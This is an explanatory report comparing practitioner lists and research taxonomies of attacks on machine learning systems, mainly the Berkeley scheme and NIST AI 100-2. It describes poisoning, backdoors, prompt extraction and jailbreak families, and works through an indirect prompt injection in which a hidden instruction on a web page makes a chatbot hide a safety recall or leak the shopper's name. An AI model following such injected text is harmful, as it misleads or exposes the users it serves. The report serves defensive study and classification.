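# Taxonomies of security risks to machine learning systems: practitioner lists and research classifications

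## What a security list and an attack taxonomy are

In machine learning, developers build a program, called a model, by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. Banks use models to flag suspicious payments, mail providers use them to filter spam, and many products now contain a language model that answers questions or acts on requests. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people attack these systems and what defenders can do in return. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject posted online between 2021 and July 2024.

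A practitioner list is a short, usually ranked set of risks that people working in security compile to direct attention and effort. One example is the OWASP Machine Learning Security Top 10, from a volunteer community that publishes free guidance on software security. A research taxonomy sorts attacks by stated properties, such as the attacker's goal or the stage at which the attack happens. One example is NIST AI 100-2, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This report uses "scheme" for both, and for the larger catalogues that fit neither description well.

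### How a model is built, and where an attacker can reach it

Predictive models classify or forecast. Their developers start with labelled examples, such as past card payments marked honest or fraudulent. A training algorithm makes a prediction for an example, measures the error with a formula called the loss function, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to reduce the error. It repeats this across the whole set many times. The developers then test the model on examples not used in training and deploy it if the results are good enough. After that, the parameters normally stay fixed while the model scores new payments. Some operators retrain the model at intervals on data from daily use, which gives outsiders a way to influence the next version.

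Generative models, which produce content such as text or images, go through the same two stages with some differences. A large language model first learns general patterns from a vast amount of unlabelled text, and developers then train it further for particular tasks (fine-tuning). In use, the software around the model assembles its input, the prompt, from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's question and often documents retrieved by a search step. The model receives all of this together, with no reliable boundary between instructions and other content.

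An attacker can reach such a system at five places.

- Training data. Someone who can add or alter examples can change what the model learns. Models that learn from the public internet are exposed here, since an attacker with little money can control a fraction of a public dataset.
- The model file. The parameters sit in a file, which many companies download from outside suppliers. Write access to the file gives control over the model's behaviour. Read access is also valuable, because, as OWASP's *AI Security Overview* points out, an attacker with a copy can prepare attacks without anyone noticing.
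- Inputs. Any user can supply these, and so can anyone whose web page or email the system reads.
- Outputs. Scores and answers carry information about the model and its training data. Generated text can also contain a malicious script that a browser then runs.
- The surrounding software: databases, user accounts, and the tools that a model can operate.

Attacks on the platform beneath a model are mostly familiar. Vassilev and colleagues leave them to existing computer security taxonomies, and OWASP likewise describes its AI guidance as an extension of an ordinary security programme. A list or taxonomy of machine learning risks therefore covers only part of what can go wrong with a product that contains a model.

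### The main attacks

**Evasion** means changing an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. Researchers did this to a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on signs. Much of the research uses calculus to search for the smallest effective change, but attackers in the field often use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, whose creators had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images.

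**Poisoning** means tampering with a model or its training data so that the model learns or does what the attacker wants. In one early demonstration, researchers fed a spam filter junk messages full of words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. Vassilev and colleagues use the term only for attacks at the training stage, while OWASP also uses it for altering a model already in service. The wider sense is more convenient because either route gives the attacker control of the model's behaviour.

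A **backdoor** is a form of poisoning in which the model works normally until a chosen trigger appears. In 2017 researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, and the trained classifier then put any picture with the patch into the class the researchers had picked. A backdoor with a rare trigger may not show up in routine measurements of accuracy, unlike the spam attack, which degrades the filter for everyone.

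**Model extraction** means copying a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it. A rival firm could send 100,000 pictures to a paid image-labelling service, record the labels it returns and train its own model on the labelled pictures.

**Model inversion** infers training data from a model's outputs. For example, an attacker could recover a likeness of an employee by adjusting a picture step by step until a face recognition model identifies it as that employee with high confidence. Vassilev and colleagues use the broader term "data reconstruction", and their glossary has no entry for "inversion".

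**Membership inference** has the narrower aim of finding out whether a given record was in a model's training data. This can do harm when membership itself reveals something sensitive. OWASP gives the example of a model trained on criminals' histories to predict criminal careers, where being in the training data shows that a person is a convicted or alleged criminal.

**Prompt injection** is text or other input that makes a language model follow instructions its developer did not intend. It is direct when the user supplies it, for example when a customer tells a shop's chatbot to ignore its rules and approve a refund. It is indirect when it arrives in content the model reads, for example when a job applicant hides a sentence in a résumé telling the recruiter's assistant to rank that résumé first. Evasion also works through inputs, but OWASP distinguishes it from prompt injection because the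 attacker crafts misleading data rather than instructions.

### Threat, vulnerability, attack, risk and control

Writers on security often use these five words loosely, but readers need to know the differences to understand any list. NIST's guidance on risk assessment covers four elements: threats, vulnerabilities, the impact on an organisation's work, and the likelihood that a threat exploits a vulnerability. A fraud-detection model can illustrate how they fit together.

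A threat is a potential cause of harm. Suppose a bank's model gives each card payment a score between 0 and 1, and the bank blocks everything above 0.8. A gang with stolen card numbers is a threat because it would profit if the model passed its payments as honest. The gang is a threat however good the bank's defences are.

A vulnerability is a weakness the gang could exploit. The bank has two: the score depends heavily on the size of a payment, and nothing stops a customer from trying again after a refusal.

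The attack is what the gang does. *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* (Howard and Longstaff, 1998) defines an attack as "a series of steps taken by an attacker to achieve an unauthorized result". The gang makes trial payments of different sizes and notes which ones succeed. It finds that the model blocks a payment of 870 euros but allows three of 290, and then uses that pattern on every card it holds, which is a form of attack called evasion. If the bank had hired testers to make the same payments, they would not be an attack under this definition, because a system's owner decides what is authorised.

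Risk is the possible harm, weighed by its likelihood and its impact on a particular system. The same weakness can carry a high risk in one system and almost none in another, so no published ranking can give the risk for a system its compilers have never seen. Evasion is a serious risk for the bank because criminals can profit from it every day. OWASP contrasts such cases with a model that diagnoses skin disease from a photograph, where the patient usually does not want a wrong answer, although a patient seeking compensation for a faked illness might. Vassilev and colleagues make no recommendation about how much risk is tolerable because they regard this as highly specific to the application.

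A control is a measure that lowers the likelihood or the impact. A cap on repeated attempts makes the gang's experiments slower and easier to spot, and a daily spending limit reduces the loss when an attack works. The bank could also retrain the model on evasive payments with their correct labels, a method called adversarial training, though this usually lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary cases. Defences of this last kind are less certain to work than a software patch that closes a known hole. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used learning algorithms lack the security proofs that some cryptography has, so many defences are trusted only because they appear to work, and stronger attacks have broken a good number of them. Instead of adding a control, the bank may insure against the loss, accept it, or stop using the model for some payments.

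One list can easily mix these levels. "Data poisoning" is an attack, "unchecked training data" is a vulnerability, and "customers lose money" is an impact, but all three might describe the same event.

### OWASP and the first Top Ten

OWASP began as the Open Web Application Security Project and was run entirely by volunteers. Its first Top Ten covered ordinary websites, not machine learning. In the January press release *OWASP Identifies Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Vulnerabilities*, Williams (2003) complained that organisations spent heavily on securing their networks but forgot the applications running on them. Attacks on those applications travelled inside legitimate web requests, so firewalls let them through.

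The list was meant to correct that neglect. Eight months later, OWASP's chair, Curphey (2003), wrote in *OWASP Survey 2003* that it was "designed to create awareness with management level executives". By then thousands of people had downloaded it and the US Federal Trade Commission had recommended it. Nobody involved presented it as complete. In the announcement, Williams quoted the computer scientist Peter Neumann as saying that the list "scratches at the tip of an enormous iceberg".

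The list has always had some use beyond raising awareness. Stephen Christey, who edited a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, said in the same announcement that customers could hold vendors to the list as a minimum. OWASP's *Top 10 2004* was labelled an "awareness document" but also urged every company to start making sure that its web applications were free of the listed flaws. By the list's tenth anniversary, OWASP could point to standards that cited it, including the payment card industry's. Engineers had come to check their work against a document written to get executives' attention, and OWASP still describes the current edition, from 2025, as an awareness document. Gaps matter more in a checklist than in an awareness document, because an engineer who relies on the list may leave the missing items undefended.

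### Four tests of a classification

Howard and Longstaff faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when every organisation that recorded computer break-ins used its own terms and nobody could combine the records. Drawing on earlier work by Amoroso, they proposed that the categories in a satisfactory taxonomy should be mutually exclusive, exhaustive, unambiguous, repeatable, accepted and useful. These six properties reduce to four tests for comparing schemes.

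1. The categories do not overlap, so that each case has one place.
2. Together the categories cover the field, so that each case has some place.
3. Two people, working separately, sort the same case the same way.
4. The result helps somebody make a decision.

The third combines "unambiguous" and "repeatable". General acceptance drops out because it depends on a scheme's readers as much as on its categories.

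Classifications can easily fail the third test. *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies* (Bishop and Bailey, 1996) takes two security flaws and shows that every scheme it reviewed allowed more than one classification of them. The paper also explains that if every flaw has a single place, an analyst can count the known flaws in each class, and the counts suggest where to concentrate repairs. If two analysts classify the same flaw differently, their counts will differ too.

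The first test is the most open to dispute. *Introducing an Evaluation Method for Taxonomies* (2022) allows for taxonomies whose classes are not mutually exclusive, and real attacks often combine several methods. Howard and Longstaff expected any taxonomy to fall short on some of their properties, since it only approximates reality. Classes that don't overlap can also fail to be useful. Howard and Longstaff considered a scheme that sorts attacks by result into corruption, leakage and denial of service. Many attacks fit exactly one class, but knowing which one gives a defender little idea of what to do.

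By contrast, a ranked list of ten fails the first two tests. It fails the first because its entries can overlap. If one entry covers poisoned training data and another covers compromised suppliers, a dataset that a criminal altered at the supplier's office would belong under both. It fails the second because its compilers fixed the length before they knew how many serious problems there were. A longer list would not solve this, because the number of things that can go wrong is potentially infinite, as the security researcher Fred Cohen says in a passage quoted by Howard and Longstaff.

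Overlaps and gaps in a list do little harm to an engineer who has a week to spend and doesn't know where to start. Two overlapping entries lead to the same dataset, which needs checking anyway, and a team can discuss ten items in a meeting but not two hundred. If the compilers have chosen well, following their order is better than guessing. Overlaps cause problems when an analyst uses the list to count incidents, because one event can be counted twice. Gaps cause problems when a manager assumes that a risk missing from the list is not a threat. The order can also mislead some readers. Ranking membership inference ninth might suit most companies, but not a clinic whose training data come entirely from patients with HIV.

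## The three-axis taxonomy of attacks on learning systems

Much of the vocabulary for classifying attacks on machine learning comes from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, that studied spam filters and intrusion detectors (programs that watch a network for signs of a break-in). Other researchers had already published individual attacks, such as adding innocent words to spam to get it past a filter. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) proposed a scheme for classifying all such attacks. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) expanded the scheme with worked examples and a survey of earlier work.

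Both papers consider a model that classifies things as harmful or harmless. A false negative is a mistake that lets something harmful through, such as a spam message that lands in the inbox. A false positive is a mistake that blocks something harmless, such as a customer's order that lands in the spam folder.

### Three axes and eight classes

The scheme describes each attack along three axes.

- Influence: a causative attack changes what the model learns by tampering with its training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and looks for weaknesses in the finished model, for example by sending it trial inputs.
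- Security violation: an integrity attack gets harmful inputs past the model as false negatives. An availability attack stops legitimate users from getting the service they need, usually through false positives.
- Specificity: a targeted attack concerns one particular input, such as a single email. An indiscriminate attack has a looser aim, such as getting any spam message through. There are many degrees between the two.

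The three axes are independent and each has two choices, so they give eight classes of attack. Barreno and colleagues illustrated all eight in 2010 with attacks on a spam filter.

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Train the filter to pass one particular spam message | Train the filter to block one particular legitimate message |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Train the filter to pass any one of several spam messages | Train the filter to block normal mail in general |
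| Exploratory, targeted | Disguise one chosen spam message | Flood one chosen inbox with replies |
| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Disguise any spam message that will get through | Flood any of several inboxes |

The causative integrity attack is the least obvious of these. Suppose a spammer plans to send the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends a harmless message with the same words in another order, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only counts words can't tell them apart, so once it has learned that the first is legitimate, it is likely to pass the advertisement too. The attack fails if the filter does not retrain between the two messages.

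The exploratory availability examples are weaker. A spammer puts the victim's address in the sender field of a huge mailing, and the victim's inbox fills with bounced messages and angry replies. The filter has made no mistake, so it is doubtful that this is an attack on machine learning. Barreno and colleagues found few real cases and suspected that an attacker with no control over training has easier ways to disrupt a service.

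The boundary between integrity and availability attacks also changed between papers. The 2006 paper defined an availability attack as one that causes so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes unusable, while the 2010 paper associated availability mainly with false positives. If a filter lets through so much spam that people stop using it, the attack violates availability by the earlier definition and integrity by the later one. The distinction still causes confusion. An open textbook from eCampusOntario defines availability attacks by their false positives, but its example is legitimate mail flooded with spam, which would be false negatives.

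### Privacy as a third violation

Neither violation covers an attacker who wants to learn something from the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), which shares its name with a later NIST document, added privacy to the violation axis. The taxonomy then has 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 classes.

In an exploratory privacy attack, such as membership inference, an attacker queries a trained model to learn about its training data. In a causative privacy attack, an attacker inserts training examples that cause the model to leak information about other people's examples. A spam filter can leak information because its treatment of certain words may hint at what its users write about. Huang and colleagues discussed privacy as a separate kind of violation, and a model can leak private information without making errors.

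### Poisoning a spam filter

In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues carried out two causative availability attacks on SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. It combines the scores of the words in a new message to label it spam, legitimate or unsure.

The researchers imagined an organisation that regularly retrains its filter on the mail its staff receive. The attacker can write any text in the body of a message but has little control over the headers, and the filter always trains on the attack messages as spam. This correct label causes the damage, because it trains the filter to treat every word in the message as a sign of spam.

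To test the first attack, the dictionary attack, Nelson and colleagues trained the filter on 10,000 messages from a public collection, half of them spam, and added messages filled with words from a long list. One version used the 98,568 words of an English dictionary. Another used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups, including slang and misspellings. When the attacker controlled only 1% of the training messages, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. They concluded that most users would gain nothing from a filter with that error rate. The attack is indiscriminate because the attacker doesn't care which legitimate messages the filter blocks.

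The 1% figure understates the attack's size because the messages were very long. At 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined. Shorter attack messages would probably be harder to notice.

The second attack, the focused attack, is targeted. For example, a contractor who wants to stop a customer from seeing a rival's bid could send the customer spam containing words likely to appear in the bid, such as the names of the rival and its products. The researchers tested the attack on 20 legitimate messages by adding 300 attack messages to a clean inbox of 5,000. (They describe this as 16% of the training mail, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.) When the attacker guessed 30% of each target's words, the attack changed the filter's label for 60% of the targets.

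Practitioners already knew about such attacks. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) divided them into type I, which get spam delivered, and type II, which cause false positives. It described a 2004 test in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to spam. The filter's precision, the share of messages labelled spam that really are spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one trial and from 94% to 84% in another. This division covers only the violation axis. The Berkeley scheme also separated broad attacks from targeted ones, a distinction that turned out to matter for defence.

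Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence that trains the filter with and without each new message and discards the message if it causes many more mistakes on a set of test mail. In tests, it caught every message from the dictionary attacks, which are indiscriminate availability attacks. It did badly against the focused attack, because a message designed to block one future email has little effect on the test mail. In the 2010 experiments by Barreno and colleagues, it removed 7% of focused attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker had guessed them all.

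The researchers did not try to poison SpamBayes into passing spam, since somebody would have to label attack messages as legitimate. Huang and colleagues considered such labelling unrealistic for a filter used by individuals or a small organisation, but not for a large web mail service, where some users are spammers. The same group carried out a causative integrity attack on a detector that learns, without labels, to spot unusual traffic on a backbone network. They added junk traffic that raised the average load by 10% during training, and the detector then missed 28% of denial-of-service attacks, up from 3.67%.

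### The attacker's goal, knowledge and capability

The three axes leave out how much the attacker knows, which affects an attack's chances of success. Biggio and Roli (2017) built the axes into a fuller, three-part description of the attacker in *Wild Patterns*, a review of the field's first decade.

The attacker's goal includes the violation (integrity, availability or privacy) and the specificity of the attack. Biggio and Roli add the specificity of the error, which matters when a model has more than two possible answers. An attacker may want a car to mistake a stop sign for anything else, or for a speed-limit sign in particular. Some researchers call the second case "targeted", so the word can mean either that the attacker has chosen a victim or that the attacker has chosen which wrong answer the model gives.

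The attacker's knowledge covers four things: the training data, the features (the properties of an input that the model uses), the learning algorithm, and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four. A grey-box attacker typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm, collects similar data, trains a substitute model on it, and prepares the attack against the substitute. A black-box attacker has no exact knowledge of any of the four and relies mainly on queries. Biggio and Roli argue that even a black-box attacker knows something about the system. For example, some malware detectors classify a program by what it does when it runs. An attacker who didn't know this might add code that never runs, which would not affect the classification.

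Capability covers the influence axis, under the now usual names poisoning and evasion, and the limits on what the attacker can change. For example, a malware author has to keep the malware working, and a spammer can't rewrite other people's email. Huang and colleagues distinguish attackers who can insert a few examples with any content, as in the SpamBayes attacks, from attackers who can alter many examples slightly, as in the attack on the network detector.

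### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Once the goal, knowledge and capability are fixed, finding the best attack becomes a mathematical problem. For evasion it has one level. The model is finished, and the attacker looks for the permitted change to an input that most raises the model's confidence in a wrong answer. Poisoning has two levels because the attacker's examples affect the model only through training. For an attacker who wants as many errors as possible, Biggio and Roli's formula is, in simplified notation:

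Outer level: choose P from Φ to maximise L(V, w\*)

Inner level: w\* is the w that minimises J(T ∪ P, w)

- P is the set of poisoned examples that the attacker adds.
- Φ is the collection of all such sets that the attacker is able to produce.
- T is the clean training data, and T ∪ P is the clean and poisoned data together.
- w stands for the model's parameters, and w\* for their values at the end of training.
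- J is the quantity that training minimises, usually the error on the training data plus a penalty for needless complexity.
- V is a separate set of clean examples, and L(V, w\*) is the trained model's loss on them.

The developer's algorithm fits the data as well as it can at the inner level, while the attacker chooses P at the outer level so that a model fitted to the mixture does badly on clean examples. An attacker who wants particular errors gives V the desired wrong labels and minimises the loss on V instead of maximising it. An attacker who does not know T uses a substitute for it.

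Solving the problem takes a lot of computation because every change to P changes w\*, so the attacker has to retrain the model repeatedly. For simple models, the attacker can instead replace the inner problem with equations that hold at its solution. Biggio and Roli consider this impractical for deep networks. They demonstrated a more efficient method, but only on a simple classifier with 200 clean training images of handwritten digits.

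The best attack is much easier to find for SpamBayes. Nelson and colleagues asked which attack message would most raise the expected spam score of the victim's next legitimate email. Adding a word to the attack message never lowers that score, so the best message contains every word the email might contain. An attacker who knows nothing about the email should send the whole dictionary, while one who knows its text only needs to send the words in it. The dictionary attack and the focused attack are therefore solutions to the same problem under different assumptions about what the attacker knows.

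### Finding new attacks and testing defences

With a model of the attacker, a developer can search for attacks before releasing a product. Biggio and Roli contrast this approach with the history of spam, in which each side reacted to the other. In 2005 spammers began to hide their text inside images. Defenders responded with software that reads text in images, spammers added visual noise, and defenders then trained classifiers on how the images looked.

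The search has to suit the model under test, as attacks on detectors of malicious PDF files show. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive strategy for evading one such detector worked for only 0.025% of the malicious files they tried. They suspected that the detector's non-linearity protected it. According to Biggio and Roli, the strategy was adequate only for simpler, linear models. Biggio and his co-authors wrote evasion as an optimisation problem for non-linear models, calculated which changes would lower the detector's score fastest, and evaded such models easily. Šrndić and Laskov later used the same attack to show that non-linear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

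Any report of how well a defence works should also describe the attacker. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against attack strength for a stated level of attacker knowledge. In their example, a robot's vision system has a defence that rejects images unlike its training data. The defence worked against small changes to an image but not against larger ones, which a result for only one attack strength could have hidden.

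In simple cases, the conditions allow a guarantee about the minimum number of poisoned examples an attack needs. The 2006 paper considers a detector that treats everything within a fixed distance of the average of its training data as normal. An attacker wants to move that average towards a particular intrusion. If the detector starts with N clean examples and the attacker needs to move the average by D times the fixed distance, the attack takes at least N(e^D − 1) poisoned examples, where e is about 2.718. With 1,000 clean examples and D = 2, the minimum is about 6,400 poisoned examples. The calculation assumes that the attacker knows everything about the detector and supplies all the new data.

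### Why the scheme has no ranking

A company cannot use this taxonomy to decide which attack to worry about first. The classes come from combining the possible values on each axis, so a class exists regardless of how many attackers use it. For example, exploratory availability takes up two of the eight cells, but the only work the 2010 survey lists under it concerns denial-of-service attacks on ordinary systems.

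The optimisation problem doesn't give the likelihood of an attack either, because it assumes an attacker who is already present and has a goal. It can only be used to estimate the damage. Researchers also tend to assume a strong attacker. Barreno and colleagues preferred to overestimate the attacker's capabilities, as is common in computer security. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* assumes that the attacker knows the victim's training data. The paper acknowledges that this is generally unrealistic but uses the assumption to analyse the worst case.

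The Berkeley group knew that its taxonomy left out the likelihood of attacks, and in 2006 Barreno and colleagues listed the calculation of risk from "probability and damage assessments" as a direction for future research. The 2010 paper accounts for damage by giving each error a cost, but has no term for the probability that anyone attacks. Biggio and Roli add that real attackers may not have the aims that a model assumes, a question researchers have since taken up in surveys.

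### What current taxonomies keep

"Poisoning" has largely replaced "causative". "Evasion" covers only part of "exploratory", which also includes model extraction and membership inference. The three violations, the levels of knowledge, and the practice of describing an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability are all still in use, including in NIST's taxonomy. Researchers also still cite the original papers. For example, *When AI reviews science* (2026), about whether AI can be trusted to referee research, cites both *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* and *Wild Patterns*.

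The definitions based on false positives and false negatives have lasted less well. They suit a filter that sorts messages into two groups. If an attacker gets a language model to insult a customer or write malicious code, the result is neither a false positive nor a false negative, so a taxonomy that covers such models needs other ways to describe the attacker's goal.

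## NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning

In the 2025 edition of NIST AI 100-2, Vassilev and colleagues kept the Berkeley group's three violations but defined them without false positives and false negatives. An availability attack disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to a system. An integrity attack makes the system fail at its intended job and produce what the attacker wants. These definitions also fit a language model that insults a customer. Privacy covers a company's secrets as well as people's data, so model extraction counts as a privacy attack, though ordinary computer security would call it a loss of confidentiality.

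### Two branches and five dimensions

The type of system is the first of five dimensions and divides the taxonomy into a predictive and a generative branch. Most industrial applications were still predictive in early 2025. The boundary is not strict, because a company can use a generative model for predictive work, such as deciding whether a product review is favourable. An attacker could then hide an instruction to the model in the review, even though the model outputs only a label.

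The other four dimensions describe the attack.

- Learning stage: the attack happens during training or after deployment. With generative models, different organisations often carry out the first round of training (pre-training) and the fine-tuning.
- Objective: the attacker wants to violate availability, integrity or privacy. The generative branch adds misuse, which means getting around restrictions that the owner has put on a model, such as a refusal to give instructions for making a weapon.
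- Capability: the attacker controls something, such as part of the training data.
- Knowledge: the attack is white-box, grey-box or black-box, much as in Biggio and Roli's review. A white-box attacker also knows about any defences.

The predictive branch has six attacker capabilities: training data control, model parameter control, control of the inputs to the trained model, source code control, query access, and "label limit". The last is a restriction, since it means the attacker can't choose the labels on training examples. The generative branch has four: training data control, model control, query access, and resource control. Resource control is the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will read while answering someone else.

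Vassilev and colleagues started from published attacks and classified each one by the objectives it can serve and the capabilities it needs, whereas the Berkeley group combined values on axes. Because the NIST taxonomy covers only published attacks, it has no empty classes, but it also does not identify attacks that nobody has tried yet.

### The attack classes and their identifiers

Each class has an identifier that begins with NISTAML. The table leaves out that prefix.

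| Group | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Availability (.01) | Model poisoning (.011), clean-label poisoning (.012), data poisoning (.013), energy-latency (.014) | Data poisoning (.013), indirect prompt injection (.015), prompt injection (.018) |
| Integrity (.02) | Clean-label poisoning (.012), clean-label backdoor (.021), evasion (.022), backdoor poisoning (.023), targeted poisoning (.024), black-box evasion (.025), model poisoning (.026) | Data poisoning (.013), indirect prompt injection (.015), prompt injection (.018), backdoor poisoning (.023), targeted poisoning (.024), misaligned outputs (.027) |
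| Privacy (.03) | Model extraction (.031), reconstruction (.032), membership inference (.033), property inference (.034) | Indirect prompt injection (.015), prompt injection (.018), backdoor poisoning (.023), membership inference (.033), prompt extraction (.035), leaking information from user interactions (.036), training data attacks (.037), data extraction (.038), compromising connected resources (.039) |
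| Misuse (.04) | None | Prompt injection (.018) |
| Supply chain (.05) | Model poisoning (.051) | Model poisoning (.051) |

An energy-latency attack sends a model inputs that take as much time and electricity as possible to process. Property inference reveals a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the share of records from people with a certain illness.

Model poisoning is most common in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model and send their updates to a central server. A compromised device can send a harmful update. An attacker usually needs to control a large share of the devices to ruin the shared model's accuracy.

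Prompt extraction recovers the developer's standing instructions. For some models and datasets, researchers recovered more than 60% of prompts with a small set of fixed requests, such as asking the model to repeat every sentence in the conversation. Data extraction recovers private information from the training data or from documents in the prompt. Researchers obtained email addresses from some models at rates above 8%, although the models sometimes attached an address to the wrong person.

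Most of the research on misuse concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's restrictions. Vassilev and colleagues divide handwritten jailbreaks into two families. The first exploits the conflict between a model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse, for example by telling the model to play a character with no rules or to begin its answer with "Sure". The second puts the request in a form the model understands but its safety training didn't cover, such as Morse code or a less common language.

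The attack identifiers do not form a hierarchy, although their numbering resembles one. The index lists 23 identifiers in 36 places. Prompt injection has a number from the availability range but appears in four groups. Model poisoning has three identifiers, one for each group it belongs to, while clean-label poisoning has one identifier for two groups. Because an identifier can appear in more than one group, an analyst who logs incidents by identifier should record the violation separately. The index also omits some attacks covered in the text. Identifiers .016 and .017 appear only in the text, and the generative half of the index has no entry for model extraction from language models or for fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals.

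The supply chain group also differs from the other four because it describes how an attack arrives rather than what the attacker wants. In a post for Cisco, two of the taxonomy's authors explained that they left supply chain attacks out of its diagrams because these attacks are not a violation specific to a model. If a company downloads a poisoned model that leaks customer data, the case belongs in two groups.

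### Clean-label poisoning of a malware detector

Suppose a security company trains a model to tell malicious programs from harmless ones. It retrains the model every month on files uploaded by the public and labeled by established antivirus tools. An attacker can upload any file but can't choose its label, so any poisoning has to work with correct labels. Vassilev and colleagues call this lack of control over labels a realistic assumption for malware detection.

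The attacker writes harmless programs that all share an odd feature, such as a rare combination of file settings. The antivirus tools correctly label them harmless. After retraining on these programs, the model treats the feature as a sign that a program is safe. The attacker then adds the feature to malware, and the model classifies the malware as safe. Classifying this attack takes five steps.

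1. The system is predictive, since it sorts files into two groups.
2. The attack happens at the training stage, although the damage comes later, when the malware arrives.
3. The objective is an integrity violation.
4. The attacker needs control of some training data, under a label limit, and control of the later input in order to put the feature into the malware.
5. The attack is black-box if the attacker guesses which feature will work, and grey-box if the attacker tests features on a substitute model trained on similar files.

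This attack is a clean-label backdoor (NISTAML.021) because it depends on a trigger. If the attacker instead used the same uploads to cause so many mistakes that customers switch the model off, the attack would be clean-label poisoning under availability (.012). If the attacker wanted the model to pass one particular program without a trigger, the attack could be either clean-label poisoning under integrity (also .012) or targeted poisoning (.024). Most research on targeted poisoning assumes clean labels, so two careful analysts could choose different categories, and the scheme would fail the test of repeatability.

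The classification matters for defence because a backdoor is harder to notice than an availability attack. The taxonomy covers work by Severi and colleagues, who carried out clean-label backdoor attacks on detectors for Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps. They chose triggers using explanation methods, which show how much each feature affects a model's decision. Some techniques for removing suspicious examples before training failed against these attacks.

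Attackers have used this route outside research. Someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a popular virus-sharing platform, and the VirusTotal service then misclassified the family. Vassilev and colleagues took the case from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacker techniques.

### Indirect prompt injection against a chatbot that reads web pages

Suppose a shopper asks a chatbot to compare three electric heaters, and the chatbot searches the web and copies text from several pages into its prompt. One seller has hidden a sentence on its page, in text the same colour as the background, telling the model to recommend that seller's heater and leave out its safety recall. The model may treat the sentence as an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues compare this weakness to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web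 form runs as a database command.

1. The system is generative.
2. The attack happens after deployment, and training plays no part in it.
3. The objective is an integrity violation, since the shopper gets advice that serves the seller.
4. The seller needs only resource control, which here means being able to edit its own web page. It never talks to the chatbot.
5. A handwritten instruction can work without any knowledge of the model. Researchers have also used optimisation to produce instructions that survive the filtering and cutting-up of documents before they reach the model.

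The case needs two identifiers because NISTAML.015 describes the attack's route, indirect prompt injection, and NISTAML.027 describes its result, the misaligned output.

A hidden sentence with a different aim could cause a different violation by the same route. An instruction to do a long, pointless task before answering, or a statement that the model is not allowed to use its search tool, would be an availability attack. An instruction to ask for the shopper's name and then open a web address containing it would be a privacy attack, because it would send the name to the seller. Researchers have demonstrated this privacy attack (.036).

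In an indirect injection, unlike a direct one, the victim is often the chatbot's user, which affects the choice of defence. Banning abusive accounts may help against direct attacks but doesn't stop a seller who has no account. Developers can train a model to give instructions from third parties less weight, mark untrusted text in the prompt, or filter instructions out of web pages. None of these gives full protection, so Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume some injections will succeed and limit the damage, for example by using several models with different permissions.

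The damage can be greater when the model is part of an agent, a program that repeatedly prompts a model and carries out the actions it chooses. An injected instruction could then make the agent run code or copy files. The 2025 edition covers agent security in less than a page and gives it no identifiers of its own, because research on the subject was still at an early stage. *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025), a set of slides from the same spring, mentioned that NIST was working with OWASP on agents.

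### How NIST compiled the taxonomy

NIST (2019) published a first draft of the taxonomy in October of that year and took comments until the end of January 2020. A new draft by Alina Oprea and Apostol Vassilev replaced it in March 2023 and was open for public comment until 30 September. The finished edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, is numbered E2023 but came out in January 2024. The current edition followed in March 2025.

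Six people wrote the 2025 edition. Vassilev works at NIST and Oprea at Northeastern University. Hyrum Anderson and Alie Fordyce work at Cisco, which had bought their previous employer, Robust Intelligence. Maia Hamin, of the US AI Safety Institute, and Xander Davies, of the UK AI Security Institute, were new to the author list. The six say they drew on a literature review, conversations with experts and their own research. The reference list has 449 entries, and the classification of poisoning attacks draws on an existing survey by Cinà and colleagues. They chose the attacks that were "most widely studied and currently effective" rather than trying to cover everything.

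NIST asked commenters on its 2023 draft about the latest attacks and defences, new trends in AI technology, and terms that needed standardising. It did not ask how often attacks happen or how much they cost. NIST called the comments essential to improving the document, but did not say which passages changed because of them.

The main changes since the January 2024 edition are the index of identifiers and a reorganised generative branch, with more on supply chain attacks and agents. The law firm Baker Botts listed the main attack types in the 2024 edition as evasion, poisoning, privacy and abuse. The 2025 edition has no class called abuse, although the word is still among its keywords.

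Corrections since publication have been small. On 1 April 2025, NIST replaced the report's file with one that updated the authors' affiliations and improved the descriptions of figures for blind readers. On 3 June, it added a note to the report's web page about an error on page x, which it planned to correct in a future revision. Page x lists all the predictive identifiers and the first few generative ones, so anyone building a tool on the index should check that note first. NIST planned to update the taxonomy every year, but in May 2026 the OECD's directory of AI policies still listed the 2025 edition.

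### Audience and purpose

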